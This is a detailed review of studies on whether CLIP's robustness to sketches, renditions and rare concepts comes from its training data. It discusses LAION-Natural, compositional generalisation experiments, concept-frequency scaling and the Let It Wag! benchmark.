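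The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers. They chose one classifier to find photographs and another to find renditions, and set a strict confidence threshold for each, so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were correct. As a result, the classifiers missed more than half of the photographs and renditions in a separate hand-labelled test. From LAION-200M, the researchers selected 57 million photographs, which became the dataset LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, and left out the other 64% of the images.

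The test sets also needed cleaning. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The researchers filtered the ImageNet test sets and also DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, including photographs, paintings, clip art and quick doodles.

They then trained small CLIP models on four datasets of about 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions:

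| Training data | Renditions in the data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random LAION images | About 4.5 to 7.9 million | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Photographs and renditions | 13 million | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Photographs and renditions | 16 million | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The model trained on LAION-Natural was slightly better on photographs than the one trained on random images, so its weakness was specific to renditions and not a result of learning less about the objects. Replacing 16 million of its training photographs with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions. This is strong evidence that renditions in the training data cause much of CLIP's success on sketches and paintings.

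The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller datasets, down to 4 million images. On most of the rendition tests, the photograph-only models consistently reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally many random images.

Photographs did help with renditions to some extent. When the researchers added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs, models that had more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture for both kinds of image. Its text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives the reverse ratio.

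### Why both results can be right

The two experiments removed very different sets of images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their strict classifiers on the 2023 dataset pruned for all six test sets and found that at least 6.4% of the images, about 12 million, were still renditions. LAION-200M had about 16 million clear renditions before pruning, so the pruning had removed only about a quarter of them. With less strict thresholds, the estimated share left rises to 11.8%, or 22 million images. ImageNet's training set, by comparison, contains about 5,000 to 15,000 renditions.

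The mixing results suggest that losing a quarter of the renditions should lower accuracy only slightly. Training on a random sample with an estimated 4.5 to 7.9 million renditions gave an accuracy only 2.5 points lower than training on a dataset with 16 million. The comparison is approximate because the random sample also contained many ambiguous images, which may have helped. Still, 12 million renditions are probably plenty for learning what drawings and paintings look like.

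The 2023 result therefore shows that CLIP doesn't need a near match for each test sketch, but not that it can recognise sketches without training on any. A model that had lost its closest matches for a sketch of a dog could still learn from sketches of other animals. Kempf and colleagues suggest that accuracy stayed high because CLIP can combine familiar objects with familiar styles in this way.

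### How far the "illusion" goes

The 2024 paper concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". OOD stands for "out-of-domain", which here means a visual style absent from the training data. The main result is convincing for sketches and other renditions, but this wording overstates the evidence.

Labelling errors are unlikely to have produced the result. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. Of the images in this set that the classifier accepted as photographs, 95% had originally been labelled as photographs. The proportion of photographs in LAION-Natural is probably higher, since photographs are more common in LAION than in this set. But even if only 2% of LAION-Natural were not photographs, that would be over a million images. Any renditions among them would tend to raise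 the model's accuracy on renditions, so a model trained only on photographs might score even lower than 17.81%.

The effect of the ambiguous images is harder to determine. LAION-Natural lacks both the clear renditions and many ambiguous images, while the random sample has both. Adding only clear renditions restored the lost accuracy, so the ambiguous images aren't necessary. They might still be sufficient, since a photo of a child holding up a drawing of a cat could help a model connect photographs and renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect such images to help considerably, but they did not test a model trained on photographs and ambiguous images without clear renditions.

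Removing a rendition also removes its text, so the text encoder has fewer chances to learn words that people mostly use with drawings and cartoons. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the image encoder's lack of training on the style. The researchers also didn't control which objects appeared in each dataset, but that probably matters less, because the model trained on LAION-Natural recognised largely the same classes well in photographs.

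All the models used the same small Vision Transformer, and the largest training sets had 57 million images, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers argue that their findings should hold for larger datasets, because the relative loss barely changed between 4 and 57 million images. This is reasonable evidence about data size, but the experiments didn't test larger models, which might transfer more from photographs to drawings.

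Kempf and colleagues independently found a similar effect on a smaller scale, using CLIP models trained on datasets of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images. In their main set-up, a model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of sketches correctly. Accuracy rose to 44.3% when the training data included other styles and sketches of the tested classes. They confirmed the general pattern with other datasets and image encoders, but lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment at LAION's scale.

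*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. The fine-tuning trained the model to stop distinguishing DomainNet images from random noise, and also used ordinary image-text pairs to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its quick doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%. But accuracy on its photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch dropped by less than two points. The fine-tuning seems to have removed something specific to DomainNet rather than the ability to recognise sketches in general, so this is weak support for the 2024 result.

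In the 2024 experiment, the model trained on LAION-Natural could still recognise some drawings after training almost entirely on photographs, though far fewer than one would expect from CLIP's usual scores. It scored 17.81% on the rendition tests, 45% of the score of the model trained on random images. Random guessing would score 0.5% or less, because each test has at least 200 classes.

"Illusion" is an even less accurate description of CLIP's robustness to other kinds of shift. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the LAION-Natural models had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions in the training data therefore can't explain CLIP's robustness on those tests. The training data may still include web photographs with the unusual angles and backgrounds found in these tests, and neither experiment removed such photographs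 as a group.

Two researchers from the LAION-Natural experiment later worked on *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of images that are unlikely to resemble anything on the web. The team applied six artificial distortions to ImageNet photos, such as rebuilding a photo out of small unrelated pictures or bent vertical lines. They then asked 58 models and 19 people to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people did better on the most severe version of the vertical lines.

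This suggests that models trained on web images can cope with some truly new inputs. However, the web-trained models in the main comparison had additional training on ImageNet's labels, so it doesn't directly test zero-shot CLIP. Li and colleagues also suspect the models used the original colours and background, which partly remain in a distorted photo but may both be missing from a pencil sketch of the same object.

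## Recognising known objects in unseen styles

Kempf and colleagues tested whether a series of CLIP models could recognise a known object in a style they had seen only in images of other objects. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and on sketches of cats, would have to recognise a sketch of a dog. Handling such new combinations correctly is called compositional generalisation. It matters because no collection of web images, however large, shows every object in every style. If CLIP can do this, its training data only has to cover the objects and the styles separately.

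### The training mixtures

Kempf and colleagues assembled smaller datasets with known contents because it is hard to know which sketches a web dataset contains. The photographs came mainly from ImageNet-Captions, with some from DomainNet, which also supplied clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. About half of the template captions for DomainNet's images named the style, and the rest used "image" or "picture" instead.

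They reserved 15 classes for testing, including lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light. In the experiments on sketches, every model had to classify the same sketches of these 15 classes, choosing among all 345 DomainNet classes. There were four main training mixtures:

- photographs only
- photographs and the four other styles, but no sketches
- photographs and sketches of the 330 untested classes
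- photographs, the four other styles, and sketches of the 330 untested classes

All four training datasets included photographs of the tested classes, so none of the classes were new to the model. The test images had to stay the same because some objects are much easier to recognise in a sketch than others, and higher accuracy on an easier set of classes could have been mistaken for better generalisation. The researchers also kept the datasets at about the same size, so a mixture with more styles had fewer images in each style.

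The first two rows of this table give the results for the four mixtures. The other rows show what happened when the researchers changed which sketches the training data included:

| Sketches in the training data | Photographs | Photographs and four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| The 330 untested classes | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Only classes that are not among the 345 possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |
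| All 345 classes, including the 15 tested | 50.3% | 44.3% |

### What the other styles contribute

Adding other styles in training raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had not trained on any of DomainNet's sketches. Clip art and paintings helped most, while infographics and doodles helped very little or slightly lowered accuracy. When the model was tested on clip art, sketches helped most.

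Variety alone is too vague an explanation, because the added styles have to share visual features with the tested style. Accuracy on paintings was 34.1% after training on photographs only and 33.8% when the other styles were added. Paintings often contain about as much detail as photographs, so training on photographs may already have given the model most of what it could use.

Other image encoders and the sigmoid loss gave similar patterns. CLIP's advantage over classifiers trained on labels was less consistent. It held for sketches in all four mixtures, but when clip art was the style left out of training, the classifier scored 30.8% on it and CLIP 27.4%.

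The benefit also shrank when Kempf and colleagues replaced ImageNet-Captions with CC12M, a larger collection of web images and texts. The "photographs only" model then scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding the other styles raised this by only 2.9 points. CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images, so the model's training data wasn't really limited to photographs. The 10.6-point gain in the main experiment came from adding other styles to a dataset that had almost none.

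### Why sketches of other classes may not help

Adding sketches of 330 other things to the varied mixture lowered accuracy on sketches of lions from 30.1% to 28.1%, although one would expect it to help. With only three training runs per mixture, the two-point drop is better evidence that the sketches didn't help than that they did harm.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model took a shortcut by associating sketches with the 330 untested classes, since every sketch in the training data belonged to one of them. If so, it would favour "cat" or "tiger" over "lion" when shown a sketch of a lion.

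The contrastive loss can easily produce this shortcut. When a batch contains a sketch of a cat and a photograph captioned "a picture of a lion", the loss pushes the sketch away from the lion caption. Sketches of cats are sometimes paired with the word "cat", which pulls them towards it, but no sketch is paired with "lion". The training data has no sketches of lions, so the loss doesn't determine how the model should score one, but a rule that all sketches score badly with "lion" fits every training example.

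To test this, the researchers replaced DomainNet's sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of classes that weren't among the 345 possible answers. These drawings should push sketches away from all 345 class names equally. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% in the varied mixture, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles.

The replacement drawings came from a different collection and covered more classes, which could explain part of the gain. To address this, the researchers kept all the replacement drawings and gradually removed the sketches of the 330 untested classes. Accuracy mostly rose as they removed more, even though the model had fewer kinds of sketch to learn from. Label-trained classifiers had the same weakness, improving from 22.2% to 30.1% after the replacement, so contrastive training isn't the only cause.

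The shortcut should matter less for common objects, since the web has drawings of most of them. When the training data included CC12M and the other styles, adding sketches of the 330 classes no longer lowered accuracy (51.7% with them, 51.2% without). But when it included CC12M without the other styles, adding the sketches lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%. Drawings that cover only some classes can therefore still lower accuracy in a larger dataset.

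Even without the shortcut, the model did worse than one trained on sketches of the tested classes. The best mixture without such sketches raised accuracy by 17.4 points over photographs alone. Including them in the varied mixture would have raised it by 24.8 points, so combining known objects with known styles achieved about 70% of that gain. The share falls to 56% when measured against the model that reached 50.3% accuracy, which probably did better because leaving out the other styles made room for more sketches. Adding a few sketches of the tested classes did not close the gap, because accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added.

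### The failure on quick doodles

Quick doodles are simple line drawings, and CLIP failed on them almost completely. After training on the varied mixture, which included doodles of 330 classes, it recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the 15 classes whose doodles were left out. Random guessing would score about 0.3%. Adding doodles of the 15 missing classes to the training data raised accuracy on them to 51.5%. The image encoder can therefore learn to recognise doodles, but what it learns about one class hardly transfers to another.

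Doodles are also difficult for models trained on far more data. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf CLIP has low zero-shot accuracy on them. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), generated training images considerably improved classifiers' accuracy on clip art, paintings and sketches, but helped little with doodles. The paper suggests a different reason for this, that the image generator's pictures don't look much like doodles.

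Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem. Doodles look so unlike other images that it may be hard for the encoder to place a doodle of a lion near a photograph of one. If the caption reads "a doodle of a lion", the encoder can instead lower the loss by placing all the doodles in a separate region near the captions that mention doodles. A plot of the embeddings showed such a region.

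They then retrained the model with captions that never named the style. The doodles' embeddings now overlapped with those of the other styles, but accuracy on the tested classes fell further, to 0.7%, while accuracy on the other classes was still 46.2%. Naming the style in captions therefore caused the separation, but not the low accuracy on the tested classes. Even when two styles overlap overall, individual classes can be in the wrong place. For example, a doodle of a lion can be among the photographs but closest to those of pizzas.

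### Comparing the networks' internal features

Kempf and colleagues' other explanation was that the network processes doodles separately from other styles, even when the final embeddings overlap. This could work for classes whose doodles were in the training data, but to recognise doodles of any other class, the model has to use what it learned from photographs and other styles, which requires shared processing.

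They tested this by comparing circuits, meaning the groups of connected neurons that matter most for recognising a class. To measure a neuron's importance, they estimated how much the class's score would change if they set the neuron's output to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}(n)=m_c(x\mid a_n=0)-m_c(x)$$

Here m_c(x) is the model's score for class c on image x, and a_n is the output of neuron n. Running this test for every neuron would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. This gave a circuit for every class in every style.

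To compare two circuits, such as those for doodled and painted lions, they used a method that repeatedly relabels each neuron according to its neighbours and then counts the labels the circuits share. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the circuits contain the same neurons with similar connections. Doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to those of other styles, while the average for the other styles was 0.268.

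That difference is modest, and the styles included in the average vary. Infographics scored 0.246, about halfway between doodles and the highest-scoring style, clip art at 0.281. The contrast is clearer for the 15 tested classes, where doodles scored 0.211 and the other styles between 0.258 and 0.278. Doodles also came last in a simple count of shared neurons and in a comparison of internal representations, which tested whether classes that resemble each other in one style also do so in another.

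Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough shared features and circuitry, but their evidence is only partly causal. Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention, so their method can estimate which neurons affect a prediction. The link between shared circuits and accuracy, however, is a correlation across six styles, and it depends heavily on doodles. Doodles look very different from other images, which could independently cause both the separate circuits and the errors. A causal test would make the network process doodles and photographs in the same way, then check whether accuracy on untrained classes improved.

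The similarity score is also a poor guide to which doodles the model can recognise. The score was almost the same for the 330 classes whose doodles were in the training data (0.218) and the tested classes (0.211), yet accuracy was 46.2% for the first group and 0.7% for the second. This fits the idea that a separate circuit is good enough for classes with doodles in the training data, but it means that a low score doesn't by itself predict failure.

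Kempf and colleagues found that models that generalised better shared more features across different styles of the same class. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each embedding into a small number of recurring features, and compared the strongest features for each class between styles. Training on more styles increased the overlap by 7 points for clip art and 3 to 4 points for sketches. They used the CC12M models for this analysis because the method extracted poor features from the ImageNet-Captions models.

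### Does this explain the earlier removal experiment?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP remained fairly accurate on sketches when trained without the images most similar to them. Kempf and colleagues compare this pruned dataset to their own varied mixture, which contained no sketches of the tested classes. They suggest that the model recognised the sketches by combining objects learned from photographs with a style learned from other drawings.

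This is plausible, since the pruned dataset still contained millions of renditions. But the pruning removed individual images that were close to a test sketch, not every sketch of a class. Many ordinary drawings of dogs probably remained, and a model could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from those, without combining separate knowledge of dogs and sketches. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that other factors need to be ruled out. A direct test would remove all drawings of certain objects from a web-scale dataset, keep the other drawings, and retrain the model.

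### Objects with unusual attributes

An object can also appear in new combinations with attributes other than style. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, tested CLIP on objects with attributes that they almost never have, such as a fluffy warplane, a straw bathtub and a checkered platypus.

The researchers combined 140 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and had an image generator draw every pair. People then checked that each picture showed the object and matched the adjective. The researchers discarded a pair if any caption in several large public datasets, including LAION, contained both words, even if the adjective described something else. They also removed pictures that closely resembled training images. About 60,000 pictures of some 21,000 pairs remained.

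In the main comparison, CLIP models chose the right object-attribute pair from the whole list for 45.75% to 70.88% of the pictures. A model that always recognised the object but guessed the attribute would be right about 3% of the time, because each object appears with about 30 different attributes on average. CLIP can therefore recognise many combinations of familiar objects and attributes that its training captions rarely or never describe.

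The test has some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's private dataset, so they can't be sure that the pairs were new to OpenAI's models. An image can also show a combination that its caption doesn't mention, such as a red badger captioned only "badger", although the search for similar images should have caught some of these. The test pictures came from a generator that was also trained on image-text pairs, and it may exaggerate attributes, making them easier for CLIP to recognise than in a photograph.

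The training data made a large difference. With the same type of image encoder, OpenAI's model scored 50.3%, a model trained on LAION-400M scored 60.7%, and one trained on the DataComp collection scored 62.8%. More data didn't always help. A model trained on a filtered version of the CommonPool collection scored 63.6%, while one trained on the unfiltered version, which had seven billion more images, scored 54.7%.

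Abbasi and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to represent objects and attributes more separately. They suggest that text encourages this separation because it uses separate words for objects and attributes, and that contrastive training passes the separation on to the image encoder. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out that this evidence is correlational.

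The correlation also has exceptions. In a test with simple coloured shapes, Abbasi and colleagues counted how many of the most important embedding dimensions were shared between properties such as colour and size. Three were shared in OpenAI's large model and seven in a smaller LAION model, but the LAION model was nine points more accurate on the unusual pairs.

### More images or more combinations

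Web datasets differ in both the number of images and the number of combinations those images show, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately using small, mostly computer-generated datasets. They trained a ResNet-50 to name two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour, and tested it on pairings absent from the training data.

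In training, each value of one property appeared with k values of the other. With ten digits and ten colours, for example, k = 4 means that the model sees each digit in only four colours. With 60,000 training images in both cases, accuracy on new pairings was 66.0% when k was 4 and 95.1% when k was 8, so the additional combinations must have caused the improvement.

Adding more images of the same combinations had little effect. In the main test, even with four times as many images, accuracy was 60–80% lower on new pairings than on familiar ones. But this result was almost inevitable because each value appeared with only one other (k = 1). If every 3 in the training data is red and every red digit is a 3, a model can't learn from any number of such images which property is the digit and which is the colour. A test on photographs of real objects is more convincing because each value appeared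 with two others (k = 2), and additional images still didn't help.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) similarly found that, in image generators, the number of distinct combinations in the training data mattered more than the size of the dataset. Architecture also matters. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a study of more than 5,000 trained vision models, reports that a specially designed architecture handled new combinations significantly better than standard ones.

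Uselis and colleagues also prove that very few combinations can be enough under ideal conditions. Suppose that an image's embedding is the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. If the training data includes red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, one can calculate the embedding of a red triangle:

$$v(\text{red triangle})=v(\text{red circle})-v(\text{blue circle})+v(\text{blue triangle})$$

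If a network represents each image as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, then red circle minus blue circle plus blue triangle gives red triangle, because the circle and blue vectors cancel. With a particular arrangement of training pairs, seeing each colour and each shape in two combinations is enough to work out all the others, provided that the vectors are sufficiently independent of one another. In experiments, networks trained from scratch came close to this additive structure only after training on more than about 75% of the possible combinations.

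Web data covers a much smaller share of possible combinations than these small datasets do. When Uselis and colleagues tabulated adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M's captions, most combinations were missing, including plausible ones such as "melted apple". Yet CLIP did well on Abbasi and colleagues' unusual pairs, possibly because web data contains a much wider variety of objects and attributes than the small datasets. Uselis and colleagues found that increasing the number of values improved accuracy even when each value still appeared in the same number of combinations.

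In another test, a small classifier was trained on embeddings from each pretrained model's frozen image encoder. On a set of abstract coloured shapes, CLIP's accuracy on new combinations was 64% when the classifier had trained on a quarter of the combinations, and 84% when it had trained on 93%. DINOv2, which trains without captions, scored 70% and 95%. On other datasets, CLIP was better than DINOv2 with colours. An encoder can therefore handle new combinations without training on captions, although captions may help with properties that people often mention.

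These experiments can show what causes a failure more clearly than web data can, but their setups differ greatly from CLIP's training. The networks trained from scratch learned from labels, and each image showed a single object with two labelled properties. Kempf and colleagues trained with captions, but on far smaller datasets than CLIP's. Neither study shows how well a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs can combine a rarely drawn object with a familiar style.

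*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tests CLIP in conditions closer to ordinary use, with real images of object combinations that did not occur in its training data. How often the individual objects appeared in that data accurately predicts how well CLIP handles the combinations. This suggests that CLIP can recognise familiar objects in new combinations, but may first need many examples of each object.

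## How often a concept appears in the training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted the image-text pairs in the training data that matched each of thousands of concepts. They found that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of matching pairs grows tenfold. They conclude that CLIP owes much of its success to having trained on the concepts in the tests, and that this shouldn't count as zero-shot generalisation.

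### Counting concepts

The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test tasks: 17 for classification, two for retrieval and eight for image generation. In the classification tasks, the concepts were class names, such as "tench" and "brushing teeth". In the others, they were nouns from the captions and prompts.

The researchers searched the captions by reducing each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counted as "dog", and listing the captions that contained each concept. If a concept's name had several words, the caption had to contain all of them. They searched the images with RAM++, an automatic tagger that estimates the probability that a picture contains a given concept. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and accepted tags with a probability above 0.7.

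A concept's frequency is the number of pairs in which the image search and the text search both found it. A photo of a dog captioned "Rex at the lake" therefore doesn't count towards "dog", and neither does a picture of a sofa whose caption mentions a dog. Checking both matters because images and captions often don't match. Even in LAION-400M, the image and text had no concept in common in 5% of pairs.

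The counts were extremely uneven. More than two thirds of the concepts appeared almost negligibly often relative to the size of the dataset. The same concepts tended to be rare across the datasets, although these ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs and their developers had filtered them differently.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. The relationship was close to a straight line when they plotted frequency on a logarithmic scale:

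$$\mathrm{accuracy}(f)\approx a+b\log_{10} f$$

Here f is the number of matching pairs and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. The table shows average classification accuracy for four models with the same type of image encoder:

| Matching pairs | CC-3M | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 57.1% |
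| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 46.0% | 70.7% |

For the LAION-400M model, accuracy rises from 52.1% to 70.7% over three tenfold increases in the number of pairs, so b is about 6.2 points. Going from 5 pairs to 50 takes 45 more pairs, but a similar gain starting from 500 takes 4,500 more. This is what the paper means by an exponential need for data. If the trend continued, raising accuracy from 70.7% to 90% would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, though it can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

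Accuracy also differs between the columns. On concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs, the CC-3M model scores 27.5% and the LAION-400M model scores 61.3%. The LAION-400M model does better on concepts with no matching pairs than the CC-12M model on concepts with hundreds. The number of examples of a concept therefore can't determine accuracy by itself. The rest of the dataset must help, probably because a model trained on many other kinds of bird needs fewer pictures to learn a new one.

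### What the controls rule out

Common concepts have more training images, so they are also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test images. To check whether this resemblance explains why accuracy rises with concept frequency, Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2023 study to remove the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to ImageNet's test photos. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. The control is limited because it used only ImageNet, while the trend covers 17 classification datasets.

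The second control used models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images and captions whose designers chose a different mix of concepts. Frequency still predicted accuracy. This is better evidence against the idea that concepts rare on the web are simply harder, since the synthetic frequencies don't come directly from the web. But image generators draw rare concepts badly, as the paper shows for three generators, so a concept that is rare on the web may have poor training pictures in the synthetic set too.

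The main plots leave out concepts with a count of zero because the searches can miss examples, but adding them back did not change the overall trend. Udandarao and colleagues say that accuracy is significantly lower on these concepts than on the others, which is true for the three smaller datasets. For LAION-400M, however, accuracy on zero-count concepts is about the same as on concepts with one to ten pairs, and for the largest model it is slightly higher (60.4% against 58.9%).

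The trend also held for different prompts, for retrieval, for two modified versions of CLIP's training method, and when the researchers counted concepts only in images or only in captions.

### A test of 290 rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test set from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M and called it "Let It Wag!", after the long tail of the frequency distribution. Half of the concepts had fewer than 100 matching pairs. Many are species of bird, breeds of dog or models of aircraft, but the list also includes eggnog, ladles and guillotines. The researchers collected the 130,000 test images through web searches restricted to pictures posted after January 2023, to limit overlap with the training data. They checked the labels by hand.

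All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on this set of rare concepts than on ImageNet. The paper's text gives the gap as up to 20 points, but in its full results the gap ranges from 11.5 to 36.8 points and exceeds 20 for 26 of the models. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

More recent results come from Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*. Their method, DynamiCS, trains more often on uncommon kinds of image. The table compares its best model with some of the earlier ones:

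| Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, base size | 68.3% | 37.9% | 30.5 |
| LAION-400M, base size | 67.0% | 39.1% | 27.9 |
| MetaCLIP (400 million pairs), base size | 70.8% | 46.5% | 24.3 |
| DynamiCS, base size (2026) | 72.6% | 52.0% | 20.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| Google's WebLI data, largest model | 83.4% | 67.3% | 16.1 |
| DataComp filtered by DFN, huge | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

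Rare concepts are still harder for all of these models, but 72% accuracy among 290 choices is still good. Accuracy depends on the data as well as the model's size. MetaCLIP and the LAION-400M model use the same type of encoder and were trained on the same number of pairs, but MetaCLIP scores 7.4 points higher on the rare concepts. Xu and colleagues built MetaCLIP's dataset by limiting the number of pairs for each common query.

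### Does frequency cause the accuracy?

Errors by the tagger are unlikely to have created the trend. Random errors would usually weaken it. Errors would be more worrying if the tagger missed the objects that are hard for any model to recognise, because difficult concepts would then look rare. But a similar trend appeared when concepts were counted from captions alone, without the tagger, and when the threshold for accepting a tag was lowered.

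A bigger problem is that each point in the plots is the mean accuracy of many concepts with similar frequencies, which hides how much those concepts differ. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, looked at individual ImageNet classes instead. For a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, the correlation between a class's accuracy and the logarithm of its frequency was only 0.38, so a straight line would account for about 14% of the variation in accuracy between classes. Frequency can predict the average accuracy for a large group of concepts quite well and still predict poorly whether the model will recognise a particular one.

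The model did surprisingly well on some of the rarest classes. Wen and colleagues found fewer than ten captions in YFCC-15M for each of 29 ImageNet classes, but the model scored at least 50% on 12 of them. It scored 72% on "potter's wheel", which appeared once, and 48% on the Kuvasz, a white Hungarian dog that did not appear at all. The caption search may have missed some examples, and a model that knows other dogs may need very little to identify this one.

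Rare concepts also tend to be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the training data. Telling a Cassin's finch from similar finches is harder than telling a dog from a boat, and the web has fewer pictures of Cassin's finches than of dogs. *LIFT+* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP is accurate on the broad groups in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photos, but poor at distinguishing its 8,142 species. The species are both rarer and more alike than the groups, so this comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of similarity. Comparing Let It Wag! with ImageNet has the same weakness.

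The best way to separate them is to keep the concepts fixed and change how often the model trains on them. DynamiCS does nearly that. Liang and colleagues sorted training images into 50,000 clusters by appearance, then changed how many images each cluster contributed:

$$S_i=\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\,T$$

Here c_i is the size of cluster i, T is the total number of images per pass, and S_i is the number drawn from the cluster. With α = 1, images are drawn from each cluster in proportion to its size, and with α = 0 all clusters contribute equally. Some clusters had over a million images and others under a thousand. At the chosen value of α = 0.2, a cluster 1,000 times larger than another contributes only about four times as many images.

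Sampling this way gave 46.5% accuracy on Let It Wag!, against 36.2% for random sampling from the same data with the same amount of training. ImageNet accuracy rose by three points. In smaller runs, accuracy on the rare concepts rose at every step from 5.1% at α = 2, which favours large clusters beyond their natural share of the data, to 20.2% at α = 0.2. It then slipped to 19.5% at α = 0.

This is good evidence that frequency has a causal effect, because the rare concepts were equally difficult in every run. The gain came partly from repeating the same rare images, so new ones might help more. The same change lowered accuracy on other concepts, including car models, where it fell from 83.7% to 74.7%. The clusters only roughly match concepts, and changing α alters thousands of them at once, so the experiment can't confirm that each tenfold increase in one concept's frequency raises accuracy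 by a fixed number of points.

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, reached a similar result by choosing which images to keep. They used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring visual features, then selected half of CC12M, favouring images with features still scarce in the selection. A CLIP model trained on this half scored 25.9% on ImageNet, compared with 20.9% for a random half and 32.4% for the whole dataset. They also favoured images whose rare features recur in similar pictures, because concentrating too heavily on rare features can hurt performance.

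### Why labels suffer more from unbalanced data

Although frequency matters, CLIP copes with uneven data better than a conventional classifier does. Wen and colleagues trained both on the same images with the same ResNet-50 encoder. They then measured how closely each class's frequency in training matched its accuracy, and how closely it matched the number of test images that the model assigned to that class. The table gives rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two orderings are identical:

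| Training data | Accuracy, labels | Accuracy, CLIP | Predictions, labels | Predictions, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

On YFCC-15M, the guesses of a model trained on class labels were strongly skewed towards common classes, while CLIP's hardly were. The link between how often a class appears and how accurately CLIP recognises it was weaker still in models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs, though it remained stronger for birds, flowers and satellite images.

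Wen and colleagues attribute part of the difference between CLIP and label-trained models to the training task. A label-trained model must choose among all 1,000 classes at every step, so common classes constantly compete with rare ones. CLIP chooses only among the texts in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 classes, and a batch of web data covers a far smaller share of its concepts. To test this explanation, they had the label-trained model choose from a random subset of classes at each step. Its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on template captions. Subsets of about 100 classes worked best.

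The density ratio suggests a related reason. A classifier trained on labels learns the probability of each class given the image, which is higher for common classes. The ideal contrastive score divides out how common a text is. This helps reduce the bias towards guessing common classes, but it doesn't help a model learn what a rare object looks like.

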